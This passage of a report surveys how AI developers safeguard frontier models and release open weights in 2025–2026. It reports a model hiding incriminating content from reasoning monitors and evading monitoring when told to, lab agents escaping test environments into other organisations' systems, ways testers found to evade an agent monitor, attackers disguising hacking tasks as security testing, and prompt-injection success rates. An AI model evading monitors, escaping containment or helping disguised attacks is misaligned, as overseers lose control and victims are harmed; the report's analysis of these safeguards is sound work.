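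Providers also relax some restrictions for customers they have vetted. Anthropic exempts some organisations from certain classifiers after verifying that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its rules in the past. It keeps monitoring them and can switch the classifiers back on. In October 2026, it introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who apply for the one that suits their work.

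Anthropic aims to block a newly discovered jailbreak within days or weeks, depending on its severity. It uses a language model to generate many variations of the attack, then trains a classifier on them. The classifier is less effective against unfamiliar attacks.

A provider can also withdraw a model altogether. Anthropic cut off customers' access to Mythos 5 after a US government order, then restored it for a group of American organisations, according to notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Withdrawal is a powerful safeguard, but it also interrupts the work of customers who did nothing wrong.

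### Claude Opus 4: precautions without a clear finding

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not established that the model needed them. But Opus 4 had clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the older rules.

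The classifiers for Opus 4 covered only biological weapons at first. Anthropic also strengthened the security of the weights, requiring two people to authorise sensitive actions and limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Speed limits help because weight files are large. If a model's weights took up 1 terabyte, a thief who could send out only 1 megabyte per second without being noticed would need more than 11 days to copy them.

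Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. A company that can add safeguards around a model can act on this uncertainty without withholding the model from everyone.

### Mythos Preview: safeguards not ready

Anthropic decided its safeguards were not good enough for Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, it gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

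Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives examples that have since been repaired. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, in video software, was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the line of code containing it five million times without detecting it. These flaws are stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because the people who maintain the software could check them.

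Anthropic said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available and would first try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model. It promised partners up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, and Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) said that, to the company's knowledge, no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and warned that some might release them without protections.

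Restricted access therefore gives defenders time, and its value depends on how quickly they use it. Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing the flaws had become the bottleneck, rather than finding them. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need such tools, but it had given access to only about 200, so in the meantime a private company was deciding whose software to protect first.

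Anthropic has since begun selling similar abilities more widely. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, went on general sale on 1 September 2026. It declines high-risk requests about hacking and biology or passes them to a weaker Opus model, while vetted Mythos users face fewer restrictions. Anthropic can keep these different restrictions in place because customers never receive the weights.

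### GPT-6 Astra: the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached "Critical", a level more severe than High in its Preparedness Framework. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so.

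A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity and develop working attacks on many well-protected, important systems, all without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the component that runs websites' code in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

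OpenAI said that releasing such a model required protection against malicious users and against the model itself taking harmful actions nobody had authorised. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened both protections.

| Safeguard | What OpenAI reported |
| --- | --- |
| Refusal training | Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
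| Classifiers and account review | Better detection of misuse spread over several conversations |
| Vetted access | Advanced hacking abilities at first only for a small group of testers, then for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue |
| Monitoring of the model's actions | Automatic checks that can stop a task, at "significant compute cost" |

The other layers matter because Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the jailbreaks. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would give an attacker a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI can look for repeated attempts and restrict the account.

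OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and warned that the checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including security work and long tasks unrelated to hacking. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, a user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. OpenAI did not give a false-alarm rate or say how much extra computing the checks use, so they are hard to compare with Anthropic's on either measure.

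One of these safeguards also became less reliable. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that the model writes while it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI emphasises that Astra broke security rules less often overall, but this test result is less reassuring if bad behaviour has become harder to see.

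### What Anthropic saw of an espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. It concluded with high confidence that the Chinese government sponsored the group. The attackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work.

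The attackers disguised each task they gave Claude as routine security testing. This let them avoid detection long enough to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually led to their detection. Claude also exaggerated its findings and invented passwords that did not work, which hindered the attackers. In a shorter account of the campaign, Anthropic first wrote that the attackers had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

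Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified victims and the authorities. By then, the attackers had stolen passwords and a large amount of private data. In one example, Claude took 2 to 6 hours to extract and sort the contents of a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the result. There was also evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams, which could carry on inside the victims' networks without Claude. Anthropic did not publish a start date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the campaign ran before Anthropic noticed it.

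Closed weights helped in this case because Anthropic could see what the attackers were doing, cut them off and warn victims who might not have known about the intrusion. But Anthropic sees only what happens on Claude, and banned attackers can move to another company's model or an open-weight one.

The approach has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports that state agencies, criminals and individual activists were all using similar automated systems. One Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations and took over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic's monitoring again uncovered the operation after it had done serious damage.

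Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in that period, apart from one case of unauthorised distillation. This is encouraging, but Mythos had few users and Fable was unavailable for most of that time.

### Customers the provider cannot identify

A provider can check its customer thoroughly and still not know who is using the model. An API key is a secret code that identifies the paying account, and anyone who steals it can send requests as that customer. In one case Anthropic described in September 2026, criminals spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with a key stolen from a victim. In 2026, someone also stole a key for public models from METR, which handles confidential information from AI companies.

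Resold access causes a similar problem. A reseller opens accounts and passes on requests from people the provider would have turned away. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attackers were using illicitly resold access to models, according to CyberScoop. If the reseller spreads a customer's requests over many accounts, the provider also finds it harder to recognise them as parts of one attack.

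Some legitimate customers have contracts under which the provider does not keep their data. A hospital or bank may insist on this. Live classifiers can still block these customers' requests, but investigators cannot review the conversations later. Anthropic acknowledges that its offline monitoring depends on its retention and privacy rules.

If someone steals the weights, the provider loses all these controls at once. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers criminals and other non-state attackers. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed it to exclude sophisticated insiders as well as insiders working for a state. It has since said protecting highly capable models against misuse by states would probably be difficult or impossible for one company alone. A closed model may therefore be well protected against most people but not against the attackers with the greatest resources.

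### Accidents inside the laboratory

Keeping the weights private also does little to prevent accidents during development. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents that year in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. No outside customer had misused the agents.

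In OpenAI's case, agents taking a hacking test compromised systems at Hugging Face, whose website distributes most open-weight models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. It later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, which suggests that it controlled customers' use of the model more strictly than some of its own tests.

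OpenAI then built a simulation with especially difficult tasks and tempting targets nearby. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is a substantial improvement, but the simulation was designed around a known failure and cannot rule out other kinds.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers could not have caught the Hugging Face problem by examining a finished model, because it arose much earlier. Apollo adds that the risk depends as much on a company's procedures as on the model. For example, the company's monitors may not cover every place where staff use the model. Outsiders need access during development to check that.

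METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had already given some support to this view. After studying non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations, but could not make them very hard to shut down.

### Who may look inside, and what they may publish

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's, along with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also reports.

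That condition affected METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers could therefore see where evidence was missing, but they had to trust METR's judgment about what it showed.

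OpenAI had also let a METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research spend three weeks testing the internal system that monitors its agents. In October, they reported several ways an agent could evade the system. They also said that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by reward, when their testing began. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

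In November, OpenAI announced a pilot with four embedded assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI, 2026). They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Assessor | Where | Agreed work | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments by six staff with employee-like access | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions; METR may disclose them |
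| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models undermine human control | OpenAI's general terms; Apollo may also explain the limits on its work |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | OpenAI's general terms |
| METR and Goodfire | OpenAI | A separate scope agreed with each | OpenAI's general terms |

Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement did not fulfil Altman's promise.

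Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) called Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential to the agreement, and Apollo staff soon complained publicly about those limits. By 5 December, Alex Meinke, its head of research, had said that OpenAI was restricting the assessment to "one part of one model's training", whereas Apollo had expected to examine training, testing and internal use. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called Meinke's description a mischaracterisation. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from the public descriptions of the pilot, and OpenAI still controls the access Apollo would need for the wider study.

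## 2026: Meta, Google, Mistral and Amazon divide their models into closed and open

Meta, Google, Mistral and Amazon all published new model weights in 2026 while keeping other models closed. They gave the public very different amounts of evidence that the open releases were safe. Outside researchers can test a downloadable model without the company's permission, but the developer cannot take back weights once it has published them, so the tests it runs before release matter most.

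| Company | Kept closed | Published in 2026 | Parameters | Licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | Muse Glimmer, 10 August | 30 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | Muse Spark Open, 15 October | 816 billion, 42 billion active | Muse Model License |
| Google | Gemini | Gemma 4, April | Up to 31 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral | A less restricted version of Large 4, for vetted testers | Large 4, 29 October | About 1.05 trillion, 49 billion active | MIT with a commercial limit |
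| Amazon | Nova | Ergo, 1 December | 1.1 trillion, 55 billion active | Amazon's own |

### Meta returns to publishing weights

Meta released Muse Spark, its first reasoning model, on 8 April 2026 without releasing the weights. People could use it in Meta's assistant, and a few selected partners got a private preview of an API. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made Muse Spark more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* explains that the company extended the API to outside developers with that version.

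Meta tested the first Muse Spark for three kinds of catastrophic risk: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, where a model acts against people's wishes and they cannot stop it. Apollo Research did some of the outside testing. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable for a model deployed within Meta AI, the company's assistant, which runs on servers where Meta can filter requests and ban users. That conclusion would not necessarily hold if other people could run the model on their own computers.

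On 10 August, Meta published the weights of a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg published a long essay, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). In *The Future is for Everyone*, a year after his warning about superintelligence, Zuckerberg called balance of power "the foundation of safety". He found it inherently problematic to claim that AI is so dangerous that only extreme concentration of power can make it safe, and wrote that absolute power has not led to safe outcomes in the past, no matter how enlightened its holders were supposed to be.

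This is a reasonable answer to the danger that one company or government comes to dominate everyone else, but a poor one to dangers that don't depend on who is strongest, such as a small group using a model to start an epidemic. Meta's own practice is also more cautious than the essay, because the company is keeping control of its strongest model. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, and that Alexandr Wang, who leads its AI work, referred to security and performance.

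On competition with China, Zuckerberg also wanted American open models to be the best in the world, but he opposed restricting foreign ones because he thought restrictions would lower the quality of the AI people can get and centralise it. Instead he asked the US government to loosen the rules on training data and protect distillation, on the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* offers a more commercial explanation. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it can give models away and put pressure on companies that have to sell theirs.

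Meta announced in August that it would also open Muse Spark 1.2. But when it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Meta released the weights of version 1.2 on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. Its Muse Model License has limited commercial terms that let many developers, but not all, use the model for free. Meta said it wanted to let people run advanced models wherever they like, including at home, and to help safety research across the field. Running the model at home takes two Mac Studios with up to 512 GB of memory each.

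Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people would be able to download it. The company reported strong safeguards in the risk categories it measured, said the model met its framework's thresholds for release, and put detailed results in the model card. It promised a full evaluation report later, but the report should have come before the release because nobody can reverse it once the model is out.

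Customers had probably been using version 1.2 through Meta's services for at least six weeks by then, because version 1.3 was already out at the start of September. That gave Meta time to learn from how people used the model and to change it before publishing. But the extra training is a safeguard that further training can wear away. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced support for fine-tuning the model, including by reinforcement learning, on the day of the release. Honest developers need these ordinary tools, but the tools also mean that Meta expected people to modify the model from the first day. A test of a modified copy is therefore more relevant than another refusal rate for the original.

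### Is Glimmer safe because it is weaker than Muse Spark?

Muse Glimmer is a dense model with 30 billion parameters that Meta distilled from Muse Spark. It works as an agent, using tools and writing code over many steps. The language model takes up less than 20 GB when compressed to about four bits per parameter, so it runs on a gaming card with 24 GB of memory. Meta said it wanted to let people use AI privately and offline. It released the model under the Apache 2.0 license, so anyone may also modify and sell it.

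Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's model card, sets out the company's safety case. Meta did not consider Glimmer a frontier model under its framework, because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark, but assessed it anyway as a precaution. It rated all three catastrophic risks "moderate or lower". For chemical and biological risk, Meta tested the model. For cyberattacks and loss of control, it inferred the rating in three steps:

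1. Muse Spark 1.0 received a rating of moderate or lower in both areas.
2. Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0.
3. Glimmer's risk in both areas is therefore moderate or lower too.

The conclusion may well be right. A model that fits on a gaming card is unlikely to be better at hacking than one that fills a server, and developers cannot run every test on every small model. But the argument works only if Glimmer is weaker at the particular skills that make a model dangerous, and "broadly weaker" describes an average. Meta relied on inference for hacking and acting without supervision, yet it built Glimmer for long tasks with tools and code, which are the skills most relevant to both. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, Glimmer solved 76% of the problems, compared with 66.6% for Google's similarly sized Gemma 4 31B.

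The inference also compares the two models as Meta built them. Muse Spark 1.0 stayed on Meta's servers, where customers could not retrain it, but Meta published Glimmer's full-precision weights expressly for fine-tuning and research. Someone could retrain Glimmer to specialise in one dangerous skill, even if its other abilities got worse. That retrained copy is the one that should be compared with the threshold, but the card mentions no test of a deliberately retrained model. OpenAI had done such worst-case testing for gpt-oss a year earlier.

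Meta published more on biology and chemistry. It compared Glimmer with two models of similar size and with the far larger Kimi K3.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Virology (VCT) | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| Biology related to weapons (WMDP) | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
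| Chemistry related to weapons (WMDP) | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| Laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

Meta concluded that Glimmer was about as capable as other models of its size and weaker than larger open ones, so it was unlikely to make new threats possible. Glimmer trails Kimi K3, whose weights anyone could already download, on all six tests. Meta also ran a separate set of tests on the obstacles that normally stop real attackers, which led to the same rating.

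But a model that ranks low among existing models can still be very capable. When expert virologists first took the virology test, they averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. If Meta scored the test in the same way, a model that can run on a gaming computer now does considerably better. (Meta's ProtocolQA scores can't be compared with the expert scores OpenAI used for gpt-oss, because OpenAI had rewritten those questions to require open-ended answers.) Another weakness of the comparison with Kimi K3 is that the baseline shifts as new models are released.

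Some of Glimmer's other safety tests measure how well it protects its user from attackers. In one, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email, to make it do something its owner did not want. The attack succeeded 28.4% of the time against Glimmer, 25.6% against Gemma 4 and 40.3% against Qwen3.6. The results can help someone decide whether to trust an agent with their inbox, but the test doesn't measure whether the model would help an owner who wants to do harm. Meta's tests of common uses ran Glimmer with filters on requests and answers, which a person running the model at home can leave out.

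### Google publishes the small models

Google has divided its models more consistently than Meta. It offers Gemini as a service and publishes the weights of a separate family, Gemma, which it builds with some of the same research. The first Gemma models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, came out in February 2024. The largest Gemma 2 model, released that June, has 27 billion parameters, as does the largest Gemma 3 model, from March 2025. The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion. Google said it wanted to help developers and researchers build AI responsibly. Releasing Gemma also gets developers used to Google's tools without giving away Gemini.

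The early Gemma licences let people use the models commercially but banned a list of harmful uses. Google also reserved the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", though it has no technical means of doing so on a computer it does not control. With Gemma 4, it switched to Apache 2.0 and dropped those conditions. Since they had never been enforceable against a determined user, the change probably had more effect on companies' legal work than on safety.

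For the first Gemma, Google argued that people could already get larger systems, so the release would have a negligible effect on overall risk. This marginal-risk argument was strong in 2024, because a 7-billion-parameter model was far behind the best downloadable models. Google supported it with more direct evidence for Gemma 2. The 27-billion-parameter model solved 34 of 76 simple hacking puzzles and almost none of the harder ones, while the closed Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62 of the simple ones. When Gemma 3 turned out to be much better at science, Google tested whether it could help people make harmful substances and reported a low risk.

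These tests covered the models as Google released them. Google tested Gemma 3's content safety without separate filters, which is the right choice for a downloadable model, but removing a filter is a much smaller change than retraining the weights.

Competitors have since published their own test results for Gemma 4. In Meta's comparison, the 31-billion-parameter version was ahead of Glimmer on four of the six biology and chemistry tests. Mistral found that Gemma 4 refused 84% of malicious requests about hacking. Such cross-checks are one benefit of open weights, although competitors have an interest in the results and can publish them only after the model is released.

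Google's main safeguard for its open models has been their small size, whether or not Google intended it as one. This safeguard becomes less effective as small models improve. Gemma 4 31B scored 43.5% on the virology test, within five points of Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters.

### Mistral tests in public for three weeks

Mistral, which used to publish its smaller models and sell access to its larger ones, now publishes its flagship. It trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres and offered it as a hosted preview on 6 October. Its stated reason for opening the weights was control, especially in security work. A closed model's provider may refuse to help with legitimate research, and losing access to a model in the middle of an attack creates a new security problem. Anthropic's customers had lost access to Mythos 5 when the company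 withdrew it on a government order.

Mistral said that during the preview it would red-team the model with security companies, vetted partners and state authorities. These testers got a version with reduced moderation and expanded hacking abilities. Testing this version is more informative than testing only the public one, though it falls somewhat short of worst-case testing.

Mistral used the preview to change the model, training it for three more weeks with reinforcement learning. It reported that the model's average refusal rate on malicious hacking requests rose from about 95% to 96.6%, and that its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of working through a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%. Large 4 scored 30.1% when Amazon later ran the same test, so the gain may depend heavily on the set-up. If Mistral's figures are right, the model it published was noticeably more capable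 than the one its partners began testing. An outside tester would need to examine the final version again, and three weeks leave little time for that.

Mistral had also promised on the first day to publish the weights by the end of the month. A developer can postpone the release if testers find something alarming, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, but a public deadline makes this harder. Mistral highlights security companies' comments on the model's usefulness, such as Booz Allen's praise for its ability to find flaws in source code. These comments are evidence about defenders' work, but they give little information about what the red-teamers managed to do with the less restricted version.

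### What a 96.6% refusal rate covers

Mistral calculated the refusal rate from the hacking-related requests in three public test sets, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. It compared Large 4 with four other open-weight models.

| Model | Refused |
| --- | --- |
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% |
| Mistral Large 4, preview | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% |

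The difference between 97% and 51% is surely real. The lead over Kimi K3 is less certain, because the sets contain few requests of this kind. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, ten of them about malware and hacking. If Mistral weighted the three sets equally and made each request once, a model that answered one more of those ten would see its average fall by 3.3 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the two models. All three sets have been public since 2024, so developers may also have trained their models on these requests or similar ones.

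A high score can mean little in practice. Kimi K3 refused 94% of these requests, but TechInformed reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations when government testers asked. Such test sets mostly contain plainly malicious requests, whereas a competent attacker disguises the purpose of the work. For example, the group that used Claude for espionage in 2025 presented its tasks as routine security testing.

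Large 4 may be especially vulnerable to this approach because Mistral trained it to help with security work that closed models decline. One test requires a model to reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then repair it. Large 4 scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused. Reproducing a flaw means making the software fail in the way an attacker would want, so only the repair is purely defensive. Mistral has a good argument that defenders need this help, but the same design means that a person who sounds like a defender can get substantial help with an attack without removing any safeguard.

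Even for plainly malicious requests, the refusal rate measures only single attempts. By the same calculation as for GPT-6 Astra, a 3.4% chance of success per attempt gives a 29% chance of at least one answer in ten independent attempts and a 97% chance in a hundred. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the true figures are probably lower.

The 96.6% figure also applies only to the unmodified model. To show how well the refusals withstand retraining, Mistral would have to publish the refusal rate after a tester had fine-tuned the model to lower it, along with what the modified model could then do.

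### Amazon's first open weights

Amazon replaced Titan with the Nova family in December 2024 and kept it closed. In the next generation, Nova 2, Lite and Pro are reasoning models that work with more than text, Omni generates both text and images, and Sonic is for spoken conversation. Customers use the models through Bedrock.

Amazon published much more about Nova's dangers than it had about Titan's. It tested Nova Premier, and later Nova 2 Lite, for the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and automate AI research. For each ability it set a critical threshold, above which Amazon must add safeguards or pause deployment. It combined automatic tests with expert red-teaming and studies of how much the model helps people. Nemesys Insights reviewed test results and Amazon's scoring for weapons, and METR did the same for AI research.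 This was more outside scrutiny than many developers allow, though neither organisation ran the whole evaluation.

On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, a model for programming and office work. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) describes it as the company's first internally developed open-weight model. In August, Constellation Research had seen little reason to expect such a release, because Amazon had invested in the companies that sell closed models. Amazon (2026) said it released Ergo because customers want the control to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data.

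Amazon's Hugging Face page for Ergo lists 598 billion parameters instead of 1.1 trillion, probably because the site counts two compressed parameters stored in one byte as one. The smallest official version takes up 626 GB and needs at least four or eight current data-centre processors, depending on the type, so most individuals cannot run it themselves for now.

Amazon's announcement concentrates on speed, cost and benchmark scores, on which Ergo trails the best closed models. Amazon kept a set of real tasks from its own businesses out of the training data and called them the most objective measure of how Ergo will perform. By the same reasoning, a secret set of harmful requests would be better evidence of safety than a public one. Comparable evidence for Ergo is hard to find, and the contrast with Nova is unfortunate because Ergo is the model Amazon cannot withdraw.

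Amazon wrote safety conditions into Ergo's licence, which *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises. People may use, modify and sell the model, but a company that hosts it for others needs a separate contract if its total revenue exceeds $20 million in twelve months. Amazon forbids fraud and attacks on other people's systems, and requires human oversight for important decisions in areas such as medicine and credit. It says it has not tested Ergo for uses that EU law classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants.

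The licence also prohibits deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. When Cornelißen wrote on 2 December, the day after the release, variants with the safeguards bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face. Anyone who uses one breaks the licence, but that does little to stop people who intend harm. A developer would also need far more than a day to study how its safeguards fail and train a better version.

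Amazon keeps some control when customers use Ergo through Bedrock, because it can block their accounts. But Cornelißen reports that, according to Amazon's cloud division, Bedrock does not store customers' data. This is good for privacy but makes misuse harder to investigate afterwards.

### The evidence for each release

In the table below, "none found" means no public account turned up, though the developer may have run tests it did not publish. The table includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from 2025, for comparison.

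| Release | Published safety evidence | Who tested it | Test of a deliberately modified copy | Hosted preview before the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | Refusal rates; biology and hacking tests | OpenAI and SecureBio, with outside reviewers | Yes, retrained for biology and for hacking | None found |
| Muse Glimmer | Biology and chemistry tests; hacking and loss-of-control ratings inferred from Muse Spark 1.0 | Meta | None found | None found |
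| Muse Spark Open | Safeguard tests and a statement that it met Meta's thresholds; full report promised | Meta | None found | Probably at least six weeks as Muse Spark 1.2, then extra safety training |
| Gemma 4 | Content-safety tests; refusal and biology scores | Google; later Mistral and Meta | None found | None found |
| Mistral Large 4 | 96.6% refusal rate on malicious hacking requests | Mistral; security companies, partners and state authorities during the preview | Partly: vetted testers had a less restricted version, but no misuse findings found | Three weeks, with further training |
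| Ergo | None found beyond the licence's conditions | None found | None found | None found |

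## 2025 and 2026: how many months open-weight models trail closed ones

OpenAI, Google and Meta defended open releases partly by pointing out that stronger models already existed. The strength of that defence depends on the lag between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. AISI describes this lag as preparation time. During those months, defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can download models of similar ability without provider-side safeguards.

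Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026. By late September, its researchers thought a comparable open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had arrived. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) puts the time since Mythos Preview was announced at five months.

### Counting the days

To measure a lag, researchers give open and closed models the same tests and look for the first closed model that scored at least as well as the open one:

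lag at release = date the open weights came out − date a closed model first reached that score

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag with the Progress Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

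The lag then grows every day until a better open model appears. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. A lag measured on release day is therefore lower than the average over time. If a new open model comes out every four months and is always two months behind on its first day, the lag rises from two months to six between releases and averages four.

The choice of tests matters even more. On the Progress Index, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, counting from the release of GPT-4o. But on the four tests that Cloutier and colleagues combined, Llama scored well below GPT-4o. No open model matched GPT-4o on those tests until DeepSeek V3 that December, so open models took seven months to catch up.

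### Four months or seven?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it reported that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in scores was 7 points.

For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points. This is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind, because four months is well within the earlier interval and Epoch had changed its method. It averaged the lag over levels of ability in 2025 and over days in 2026.

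The two figures for 2026 also seem to disagree with each other. According to a separate Epoch analysis, the best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, closed models need almost seven months to gain 8 points:

8 points ÷ 14 points per year × 12 months = 6.9 months

Epoch itself compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

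Most of the disagreement comes from how Epoch decides that an open model has caught up. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates the index many times from random selections of the benchmark results. If the open model beats an earlier closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch counts it as caught up. An open model can therefore count as caught up even when the best estimate of its score is lower than the closed model's.

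Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, was released on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so by the scores alone K2.6 was at least five months behind. But K2.6's score could plausibly have been anywhere from 148 to 159, so under Epoch's rule the two models may count as level, and the lag may be counted from a later date.

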